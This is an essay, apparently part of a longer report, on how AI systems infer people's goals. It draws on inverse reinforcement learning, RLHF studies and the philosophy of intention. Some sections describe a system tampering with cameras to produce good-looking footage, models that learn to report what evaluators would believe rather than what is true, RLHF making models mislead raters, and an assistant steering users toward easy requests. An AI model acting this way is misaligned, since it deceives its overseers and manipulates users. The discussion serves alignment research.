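Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. He imagined an "easy" version of goal inference, where the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought even this problem was wide open.

Christiano argues that better prediction of behaviour doesn't solve the problem of inferring a person's goal. With a perfect model of a person, a machine could do what the person would do, errors included. To do better, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are errors, and Christiano calls this model of mistakes "the main affair". A crude model of mistakes is good enough for narrow tasks. A system can learn to drive from A to B by assuming that drivers are nearly rational and sometimes make mistakes,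 but he doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people fall short of rationality is about as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes the same distinction for inverse reinforcement learning, the field of AI that infers reward functions from behaviour. A system that only has to imitate a person can use any reward function that helps it do so, whether or not the person has it, but a system meant to find out the person's preferences needs the one the person actually has.

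Prediction of people's choices has improved. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This may be because the model's choices are close to typical, while each person has individual tastes. But if most people choose the richer life because they overestimate how happy money would make them, the model will predict that choice without showing that it is a mistake.

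### Learning people's errors from data

One possible solution is to learn the planner as well as the goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumes the wrong bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

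Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that an actor plans the same way in similar situations. The reversed pair also satisfies this assumption, so they further assumed either that the actor is close to rational or that the system is given her goals in some tasks. Those goals would have to come from somewhere, such as an experimenter's instructions.

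The test used simulated actors in grid mazes. Each maze had seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some actors planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or easily tempted by small rewards nearby. Every type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how the actors planned, then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. The score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would get if it relied on the inferred rewards. Averaged over all 12 types, the network scored 67% when it assumed perfect planning, 80% when it assumed noisy rationality, and 89.5% when it learned how the actors planned from tasks with known rewards.

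In their supplementary results, Shah and colleagues also report how often each method predicted an actor's moves after the walls had changed. The table shows the results for actors who planned perfectly.

| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning program, correctly assuming near-perfect planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87.3% | 61.3% |
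| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning, then adapts | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with no assumption about rationality predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the actors wanted. The exact program predicted behaviour poorly but learned much more about the actors' goals. Its predictions were probably poor partly because several moves are often equally good, so a model can infer the right goal and still predict the wrong move. The 2.6% is a little suspicious, since the paper lists exactly that figure for all 12 types of actor, but another network without the starting point did no better, averaging −3.9%. As the theorem would lead us to expect, a developer can't tell from a test of prediction whether a system has found the goal.

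In Shah and colleagues' experiments, learning the planner from known goals gained about 10 points over assuming noisy rationality. Replacing the exact program with a network, which plans only approximately, lowered the score by about 11 points for perfect planners. The gain and loss look similar, though the researchers say the loss dwarfed the gain. Better networks would reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions. The researchers knew the right answers because the actors were programs.

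The alternative is to build in knowledge of particular biases by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes models of risk-sensitive people, and of people who overvalue immediate rewards, this way. Researchers had built such models before Shah and colleagues ran their tests. A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an observer who didn't know she was an optimist might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

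The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of possible answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to methods that treat everyone's comparisons as less reliable whenever a question is likely to trigger a bias, because these methods also discount the people who avoided the bias. It argues for adjusting the assumed reliability of each person's comparison separately. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias, because the comparisons alone can't determine that.

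### Evidence or standard

If some assumption is unavoidable, it is reasonable to include trust in observers. Trusting them can mean either treating their judgments as evidence about some fact or giving them the authority to decide, a distinction Coyne (2026) draws in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. (Their job may also be only to apply the designers' own views to new cases.) It makes sense to prefer people who are well placed to know when their judgments are used as evidence. If people have authority, for instance as a representative sample of the public, their answer counts because of who they are and doesn't have to match anything else.

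A representative sample of people may have some authority to decide what a chatbot is allowed to say, but it is hard to see why they would have any authority to decide whether one particular woman wants to go to the market. Armstrong's fourth step doesn't require them to have that authority, since "informative" describes evidence.

The difference shows when observers are wrong. If the judgments of the people on the balcony are the standard, a system that infers that the woman wants B has made an error, even if she was going to B. If their judgments are evidence, the system can weigh them against her regret, or against the fact that she has never noticed the gap. It can also use the observers' own corrections, since most of them would presumably take back their judgment if told that she doesn't know about the gap. A system that treats people's judgments as evidence could use that second answer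 to correct the first, whereas a system built to match the first answer would not use the second.

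## Is there a fact about the goal beyond what an interpreter would say?

Observers' judgments can be evidence of an actor's goal only if there is a fact about her goal for them to get right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what that fact would be. Realists say it is a state inside her that causes her to act. Interpretationists say she has whatever goals the best interpretation of her would attribute to her. A third view is that there is no such fact until someone decides how to interpret her. Whichever view is right, we also need to know how much weight to give what she says about her own goal.

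### Goals as causes

Suppose a woman wants to go to the market but turns towards the station out of habit. A realist would say that some inner state of hers represents the market as her destination. Observers see only its effects, so they could all be wrong about it, just as every doctor who examines a patient could miss the same disease.

Plans that go wrong are good evidence for realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. She can no longer get home by the shortest route, so it is hard to explain why that is still her aim without mentioning the intention behind her walk. Someone can also intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no behaviour to interpret. According to the entry, the orthodox view among philosophers of action explains intentional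 action by intention as a mental state.

Jerry Fodor held an especially strong version of realism, in which beliefs and desires are formulas written in the brain in a "language of thought". Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls this "industrial-strength Realism" and objects that orderly behaviour doesn't need an equally orderly cause. He illustrates this with two sets of striped pictures. For the first set, a program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots and added random errors. For the second, the black dots started out clustered around certain points, and a program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots and gave them all the majority's colour. "Black and white stripes" describes both sets well, although only the first program contained a rule for printing stripes.

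Goals might work like the second set of pictures. The woman could regularly head for the market, ask the way there and be annoyed when she misses it, without any one part of her brain storing the instruction "go to the market". It would be odd to conclude that she doesn't want to go. A realist can reply that the cause is spread across her whole brain. But realism then begins to resemble interpretationism, because the realist has to say which of the brain's many states add up to wanting to go to the market, presumably by looking at what those states lead her to do.

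### Goals as the best interpretation

Donald Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter" who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to use her words, actions and surroundings to work out what she means, believes and wants. The interpreter needs charity, which means assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the things around her. If she opens an umbrella when it rains, the interpreter should first suppose that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson uses the constraints on a successful interpreter to infer what a correct attribution requires. On the interpretationist reading, a fully successful interpreter could not miss any fact about her goals.

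The principle of charity rules out one of the rival accounts of the woman at the corner. In the reversed account, she hates the market and so systematically works against her own wishes. An interpretationist can reply that this doesn't describe goals, because having goals partly means being roughly rational. The greedy account, in which she wants to do exactly what she does, is harder to rule out because no account could make her more rational.

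Dennett's version of interpretationism has a better answer to the greedy account. An interpreter who takes his "intentional stance" treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If a friend knows that the woman wants to go to the market, he can predict that she will accept a lift there, ask for directions if she gets lost, and turn round if someone reminds her. Knowing only that she wants to do whatever she does wouldn't help him predict anything.

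Dennett uses data compression to explain when a pattern is real. Each of his pictures has 900 dots, so listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. It can be shorter to say "stripes" and then correct the errors. If a share n of the dots are the wrong colour, at random, the corrections take about

900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)]

bits. That is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 730 if 25% are wrong, and the full 900 if half are wrong and the stripes have disappeared. The pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By this test, a person's goal can be real even if no one ever notices it.

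The same data can contain two real patterns. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Suppose they each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. Both are right 850 times, both are wrong 50 times, and each is right alone 50 times. Each is therefore right 90% of the time, but they disagree 100 times. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by studying the disagreements. These can be serious, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right about this, his account of Ella needn't be closer to the truth overall, and that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs and desires.

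Davidson also accepted that two interpretations could be equally good, but he compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones would bet on different outcomes.

Critics argue that Dennett's test for having goals is too easy to pass. Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming it is rational. A thermostat would then want the room to be warm. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that we should speak of beliefs and goals only when doing so unifies events that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat probably fails Bennett's test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. If a woman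 takes a bus, questions a stranger and climbs a fence, her wish to reach the market unifies three physically different actions.

### Goals as a stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, starts from Dennett's idea but draws the more radical conclusion that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose. Dennett's stance is meant to predict behaviour, while Armstrong's is meant to work out people's preferences so that someone can satisfy them. The planner-reward theorem shows that this takes more than good prediction.

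Most people don't notice that they are taking a stance, because they instinctively take the same one towards each other. Armstrong calls the mental machinery behind this instinct an "empathy machine". He suggests that people's goals and their ways of predicting one another evolved together, so empathy predicts human behaviour well. A superintelligent AI without this machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong".

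Armstrong was replying to an objection from a commenter called Veedrac. The theorem treats goals and planners as abstract functions, and reversing both adds almost no complexity. But a person is a physical object, and Veedrac argued that simplicity might still distinguish someone who competently pursues a good outcome from someone who pursues a bad outcome so incompetently that she always brings about the good one.

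We can develop the objection by asking how the woman learned the way to the market. She tried various routes, and her brain strengthened the habits that got her there. If she really hated the market, her brain would have had to strengthen the habits that led to what she hated. A defender of the reversed account could say that it did, and swap the labels "reward" and "punishment" throughout the learning process. The physical process would then be the same on both accounts. But "wanting" something ordinarily means, roughly, being in a state that makes us seek it, learn how to get it and try again when we fail. If that is what the word means, there is a physical fact about whether she wants to go to the market.

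Armstrong could reply that using the word this way is already a stance. Even if he is right, people who share a stance can still make mistakes. Whether Paris is above Madrid on a map depends on the convention that north is at the top, but anyone who accepts that convention and puts Madrid above Paris has made an error. Similarly, if observers agree to treat habits as possible errors and regret as a sign of a frustrated wish, the facts about the woman determine whether she wanted to go to the market, and the observers can still get her goal wrong.

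### The actor's own word

The obvious way to find out someone's goal is to ask her. Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that people can say what they are doing without looking. Someone writing her name with her eyes closed knows what she is writing, while everyone else has to read it. Observers still get a lot right. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that when people describe what someone is doing, they usually list things she is doing intentionally.

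In an example of Anscombe's, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists say butter, but there is margarine in the basket. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. A goal-inference system has a third task. It has to work out the shopper's list from the basket, and if he bought margarine by mistake, the right answer is butter.

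Anscombe gives the actor this authority without treating an intention as an inner event that starts the action. She argues that intentional actions are those for which it makes sense to ask "Why?" and expect a certain kind of answer, such as "to make tea". In her view, calling an action intentional doesn't mean that it has some extra feature when the actor performs it.

*How We Know What We're Doing* argues that we infer what we are doing from our intentions, rather than knowing it in this special way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's example of a man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be doing it intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. But he knows what he is trying to do, which is what matters for goal inference.

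Davidson explained the actor's authority by pointing out that a listener has to interpret her words, while she normally doesn't. If she says "I'm going to the bank", an observer may wonder whether she means the river, but she can't wonder about that in the same way. This is a reason to presume that she is right about her own mind, but not a guarantee.

*Self-knowledge* (Wright, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of statement that people can make about themselves without evidence. If someone sincerely says that she has a headache, and understands the words, then she has one. Her statements about her beliefs, hopes and intentions have weaker authority, because she may be deceiving herself. Other people can reject such a statement if it prevents them from making sense of what she does. But they can't reject all of them, in the way they might learn never to trust a person with poor colour vision about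 colours. If they thought she was sincere and yet generally wrong about what she believed and intended, they could hardly regard her as having a mind.

Wright has also proposed that a person's own judgment can help make it true that she intends something. Hosseinkhani describes this as the view that her judgments, formed under ideal conditions, constitute the facts about what she intends. For example, a woman decides to walk to work every day, and a friend asks whether that includes days when it snows. If she has never considered snow, then when she answers "no" she is deciding what her plan is rather than remembering it. Hosseinkhani argues that Davidson's view is closer to this than to the view that other people's judgments settle what she intends. It is difficult to specify the ideal conditions because they have to exclude self-deception, and it may be impossible to tell whether someone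 is deceiving herself without already knowing what she intends.

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about our own attitudes indirectly, by using on ourselves the abilities we use to read other people. On his view, we can introspect perceptions and mental images, but we have to interpret them to find out what we want. His National Humanities Center essay, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), cites studies in which people claim thoughts they almost certainly never had, and make the same errors about themselves as they make about others. Some of his opponents now accept that people sometimes read themselves this way, but hold that people also have a more direct method. If Carruthers is right, the actor infers her own goal as an observer would, though with much more evidence.

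Wright discusses a passage from Jane Austen's *Emma* that suggests a reply. Emma hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, is surprised by how much this upsets her, and realises after a few minutes that she loves him herself. She is interpreting herself, and a real person in her position could be wrong. But her evidence is that Harriet's love upsets her, and she knows this without interpreting herself. Wright concludes that self-interpretation can't be the basic way people know their own minds. Carruthers could answer that Emma also interpreted her first reaction, too quickly to notice. The passage therefore shows only that self-knowledge can't all depend on conscious interpretation.

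### Three cases

A spy works in a ministry for thirty years, waiting for an order to betray it. The order never comes, and he dies with a reputation for loyalty. If his goal were whatever his colleagues said it was, he would have been loyal and deceived no one. Realists can say his colleagues were wrong because he intended to betray the ministry all along. Interpretationists can also say they were wrong, because the best interpretation would take account of the codebook in his attic and what he would have done if the order had come. Dennett treats statements about beliefs as indirect measurements of how a person is disposed to behave, including in situations that never arise. Even on Armstrong's view, people who took their usual stance and knew all this would call him a spy.

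In the second case, the actor is wrong about himself. A man driving to his former girlfriend's flat sincerely says he is only going to return her books. He then realises he has left the books at home, but he keeps driving. According to Anscombe, a person can't be doing one thing in order to achieve another if he accepts that the first won't achieve the second. So the man is no longer driving there to return the books, even if he still says he is. Wright would allow us to reject his statement because it makes no sense of his behaviour, and Carruthers would say he has misinterpreted himself. A friend who knows the couple's history may understand his motive better than he does. But the man still knows he is driving to her flat, which people watching from the roadside don't.

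The third case is a man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday until he dies, a year before she does. He may have wanted her company or her money, and everything he did fits both. If he would have stopped visiting had she lost her fortune, realists and interpretationists would both take that as evidence that he wanted the money. But suppose everything he would have done, said or felt in any situation also fits both goals equally well. Dennett would say there is no further fact to find. A realist could insist that only one desire caused the visits, but it is hard to see what difference that would make. On Wright's view, if someone had asked the man, his honest answer might have helped to settle what he intended.

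If there is no fact about which of the two goals the nephew had, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 leaves nothing out, and a dataset that records one of them as his true goal is wrong.

### An interpreter with all the evidence

Interpretationism ties goals to interpretation, but it may not favour scoring models against human observers, because a few people who watch a short clip are not the interpreters its defenders have in mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains that, for Davidson, we can ascribe a belief to someone only against the background of a very large number of her other beliefs. *Davidson and the omniscient interpreter* notes that he even imagined an interpreter who knows everything, in an argument against scepticism. For Dennett, a pattern can be real even if no one has found it.

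The people on the balcony were therefore wrong about the woman by interpretationist standards too, because an interpreter with all the evidence would know she had never noticed the gap in the wall. Their shared judgment is only an estimate of what that interpreter would say.

An interpretation can also fit the behaviour and still be bad. Dennett's example is someone who defends a theory about a woman with a gun by claiming she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. More evidence usually makes it harder to defend a wrong interpretation without inventing excuses like this.

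Researchers can't consult an interpreter who has all the evidence, but they can give raters more of it, such as what the actor did next and what she said about it afterwards. If twenty people watch a ten-second clip of the spy at his desk and say he is loyal, while one person who has found his codebook says he isn't, an interpretationist should believe the person who found the codebook.

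## Which standard should an AI assistant be held to?

The main argument for the actor standard is that an assistant acts on the goals it infers, so the user bears the consequences when it misreads them. If it books the wrong train or deletes the wrong file, it doesn't help the user that twenty strangers would have made the same guess.

A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a user wants either A or B, and the right help is worth 1 to her and the wrong help −1. Asking her which she wants takes time and irritates her, which lowers the value by 0.5, so asking first and then helping correctly is worth 0.5. Observers who watch people like her give A a probability of 0.8, and so does a system fitted to their judgments. The system therefore calculates that helping with A straight away has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so it doesn't ask.

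| | Average value if 8 in 10 want A | Average value if 3 in 10 want A |
|---|---|---|
| Help with A | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Help with B | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If 8 in 10 such users want A, the system is right not to ask. If only 3 in 10 do, its help is worth −0.4 on average, which is worse than no help. A calibrated system would expect 0.4 from its best guess, B, so it would ask and get 0.5.

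With these values, helping without asking is better than asking only if one goal has a probability above 0.75. The observers' error is harmful because it takes the system over that threshold. If the wrong help had a value of −10 for the user, the threshold would be about 0.95, and even the system fitted to observers would ask. But a higher threshold doesn't protect users from a system that is almost certain of the wrong goal. The people on the balcony reached odds of 729 to 1 for the wrong goal, so a system that copied them would still act without asking.

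In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues make the related argument that algorithms trained on people's behaviour should infer the mental state behind it. They point out that designers often train an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping to learn another. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what people like, and people often click mindlessly. Similarly, an algorithm trained on a radiologist's diagnoses will also learn the ones she made when tired, although a hospital would want her considered judgment.

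The same argument applies to observers' labels, since giving a label is also behaviour. A tired rater may click "wants to cross" without much thought. A system that learns from her clicks has to work out what she would say on reflection, and then whether the pedestrian really wanted to cross. Kleinberg and colleagues explain why these inferences are necessary, but making them still requires normative assumptions.

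### Learning what evaluators will believe

A system trained on people's judgments can learn to predict what they will believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme case. A machine predicts what its cameras will show and chooses plans that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those plans would involve tampering with the cameras. The machine needs information about the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but people who see only the footage would notice nothing wrong.

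The developers want to extract that information, so they train the system to answer questions using cases where people know the answers. The system could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the machine's internal model represents, or a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the evidence available to people. Both do equally well wherever people are right.

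This also applies to goals. Suppose a system has watched the woman for months, and its internal model represents both her wish to reach B and her ignorance of the gap in the wall. If someone asks where she is going, a direct translator would answer B, while a human simulator would answer A because that is what the people on the balcony would say.

Ordinary training can favour the simulator over the translator, because the simulator matches the observers' labels even where they are wrong. If developers removed the wrong labels, the two would score equally, so training would still not favour the translator.

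A simulator contains a model of human judgment, which should also be useful for predicting other things about people. Developers might hope to detect simulators by this usefulness and penalise them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the simulator is scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to another task. If simulating people is much simpler than translating the machine's internal model, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than a direct translator, and a preference for simplicity would then still select it.

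More recent work still treats this as an open problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal diagrams to define what it would mean for a system to report its beliefs honestly. They write that one natural but undesirable way for a system to generalise from its training is to give answers that people would judge to be true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) says that recent evidence suggests the gap between what models represent and what they say exists in practice as well as in theory. Some of that evidence comes from researchers who, without using labels, found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether statements are true.

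Training on human approval can also make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people working under time limits were more likely to accept models' wrong answers after the models had been trained this way.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality of each judgment, and then asking for an ideal evaluator's judgment. For goal inference, developers could mark whether each label came from someone who saw a three-second clip, someone who saw the whole day, or someone who also heard the actor's explanation. They could then ask the model what someone with all the evidence would say. This would be close to the well-informed interpreter in the previous section. But the model would have to extrapolate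 beyond any evaluator it had learned from, and it might only learn to imitate a more confident observer.

An actor often knows what she is trying to do, whereas in the hardest cases of camera tampering that Christiano and colleagues consider, no person knows the truth. Developers can therefore collect scenes where observers and actors disagree about the goal and check whose account the system's answers match. Actors' reports aren't fully reliable, but developers can still use them to detect a system that only repeats what observers would say.

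### What raters' preferences depend on

Most chatbot training uses a different kind of human judgment. In RLHF, raters compare possible answers, and developers often describe the results as human preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that these comparisons are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater judges, for example, how well an answer follows the instructions, not which answer she would want for herself or which would be best for the user's life. A system trained on her comparisons can therefore learn what counts as a good answer of that kind without learning what a particular user is trying to achieve.

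A rater's preference also depends on what she believes about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, and one who thinks it might swerve should prefer the long one, even if they have exactly the same priorities.

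Standard methods assume that raters judge what happened in a clip, or judge it as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that a rater imagines how the agent will act and judges each move accordingly. In one of their examples, a risky move leads to a point where the agent can win 10 or lose 10, while a safe move always gives 0. If the agent makes the losing choice 60% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2. A rater who expects perfect play values the risky move at 10 and recommends it.

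They measured the effect of such mistakes using simulated raters and an agent in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 on average when the rater knew this, and 3.47 when the rater thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed it was perfect. But an agent that moved at random one time in ten scored higher with a rater who assumed it was perfect than with one who knew the correct rate (3.11 against 1.47).

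To see whether beliefs affect real raters, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules and another group a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. The analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

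People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes was the more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups presumably had similar priorities on average. A system that ignored their beliefs would still infer that one group cared more about safety than the other. This is the same error as assuming that the woman knows about the gap in the wall, except that here the system misreads the raters' own goals.

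Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's limitations, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves. This should help developers train a better driver. If developers also want to know how much people care about speed and safety, they need to record what each rater believed when she made her choice.

### When observers' interpretations matter

Some tasks require an assistant to predict how people will interpret an action. Suppose a manager writes "Great, another Monday meeting" and asks her assistant whether to send it. She knows it is a joke, but the sarcasm studies showed that readers often miss jokes, and she wants to know whether her colleagues will take it as one. The assistant should therefore predict their interpretation, even if they would be wrong about what she meant.

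The designer of a kitchen robot has a similar problem. She knows the robot is carrying a knife to the dishwasher, but a cook who thinks the robot is coming towards him may jump back and hurt himself. To prevent this, she needs a model that predicts what the cook will think, including his likely mistakes. A model that always output the robot's real goal would be useless for this purpose.

Observers' judgments are also valuable when people are trying to make themselves understood. A woman who points at a cup expects others to see which cup she means, so if most people would think she means the blue one, she probably does. For the same reason, an assistant should usually start with the ordinary meaning of a gesture or request. But if someone says "Tuesday" and their ticket is for Thursday, they probably didn't mean Tuesday. Observers' interpretations are good evidence of what a person trying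 to communicate wants, but the assistant should still be held to the person's actual goal.

In contract law, a reasonable interpretation can count for more than what someone privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer had signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking, but Virginia's highest court held him to the agreement because Lucy had good reason to take it seriously.

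This rule protects people who rely on a promise and can't see into the other person's mind. It matters for an assistant that negotiates on a user's behalf, because suppliers must be able to rely on the assistant's messages. The assistant needs to infer what the user wants to buy and predict how the supplier will reasonably understand its offer. If it gets that prediction wrong, the user may end up with a contract she didn't want, even if the assistant correctly inferred what she wanted.

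Even in contract law, the standard is how a reasonable person in Lucy's position, with Lucy's knowledge, would have understood the agreement, not simply what most observers would say. If Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking, Lucy couldn't have enforced the agreement, however serious it looked to other people in the restaurant.

### Goals that people would reject later

The actor standard tests whether an inference matches the person's true goal, but acting on a correct inference can still be a mistake. Suppose a man comes home furious and asks his assistant to email his resignation to his boss. The assistant may be right to infer that he wants to resign that night, but he may regret the email the next morning.

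Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can all differ for the angry man. His instruction is to send the email, and his intention may be to make his boss take him seriously. If he were calmer, he might prefer to wait. It may be in his interest to leave the job, but only once he has found another. Researchers don't always say which of these they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

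One response is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if he knew more or had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. It works when someone changes his mind because he has learned something. But people also take up an art to come to appreciate it, or lower their hopes because they live under oppression. Their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones, so an assistant can't decide which to serve just by asking which are better informed.

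An assistant can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge systems only by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences, we can't distinguish those that respect people's agency from those that shape their preferences. Judging an assistant only by how accurately it infers people's goals has the same problem. If an assistant suggests the same restaurant every Friday until its user stops considering others, it will become very good at predicting where she wants to eat because it has shaped her preference.

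Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow society's ideal of a good assistant instead of treating the user's preferences as its target. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It would recognise that her values can take priority over an immediate request and might refuse to help her harm someone else. They accept that society would still have to decide the details.

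Other recent papers make similar points. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that standards appropriate to a system's role may sometimes override preferences, and *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent human preferences can be a bad target.

These proposals risk paternalism. If an assistant refuses to send the email because most people think resigning is unwise, strangers are deciding what the man may do with his job. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate learning how to assist people from learning what each user prefers. The public could therefore decide that assistants should offer a delay before sending angry emails, without deciding whether this man wants to resign. The assistant would still have to infer his goal correctly, at least so that it could explain what it was delaying and let him insist.

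An assistant that earns a reward for each completed request may steer users towards easier requests. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing it to have no preference between sequences of requests, building on earlier work about AI systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down. One objection to that work is that a system able to plan ahead could still exploit such a rule.

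Suppose 9 in 10 requests turn out to be easy, and users drop half of all requests, whether easy or hard. The assistant then completes 45 easy requests and 5 hard ones out of every 100. It could instead persuade users to drop all 10 hard requests and only 40 of the 90 easy ones. Users would still drop half of their requests, and the assistant would complete 50 easy ones, but people with hard problems would get no help. A good assistant wouldn't manipulate users this way, but writing down that ideal doesn't ensure that a system will follow it.

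### Inferring values from other values

An assistant could handle momentary goals better if it knew why the user had them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him near one, because he probably values his health.

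In another of the paper's examples, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A system that records only what she chooses might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx would have it represent the vaccination as a means of avoiding flu. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its value to her is

V(vaccinated) = [expected value if vaccinated] − [expected value if not vaccinated]

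where both expectations use Miriam's own beliefs. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. If she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 8%, it is worth −8 − (−20) = 12. If she then learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value drops to 0. An assistant that knows her reason can tell her about the problem, while one that has learned only that she likes vaccinations will book another.

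Inferring Miriam's reason from her choice is less certain. She might be a nurse whose hospital requires the vaccination, in which case avoiding flu may have little to do with her choice. People's success with scorpions also doesn't show that they can predict more personal trade-offs. The surrogate studies showed that even patients' relatives are often wrong about which treatments the patients would choose.

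De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do when a value depends on a false belief. Suppose a man values the enjoyment of smoking at 10 and believes the harm to his health amounts to −1, so he values smoking at 9 overall. If the harm is really −50 by his own priorities, the correct total is −40. The actor standard identifies what he is trying to do when he asks for cigarettes, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should help him buy them.

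A model that represents beliefs and values separately at least shows where the disagreement lies. The assistant could tell the man about the risk and see whether he changes his mind. If he still wants to smoke, he may value the pleasure more than the assistant thought, or he may not believe what it told him. Either way, the assistant learns something about him that it couldn't have learned by assuming his informed preference was the real one.

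### Asking or inferring silently

In the example at the start of this section, asking always revealed the user's goal. Real answers are less reliable. If 7 in 10 users want B and each user's answer is right 90% of the time, asking and then following the answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. Helping with B without asking is worth 0.4. With these values, asking is better only if answers are right more than 95% of the time.

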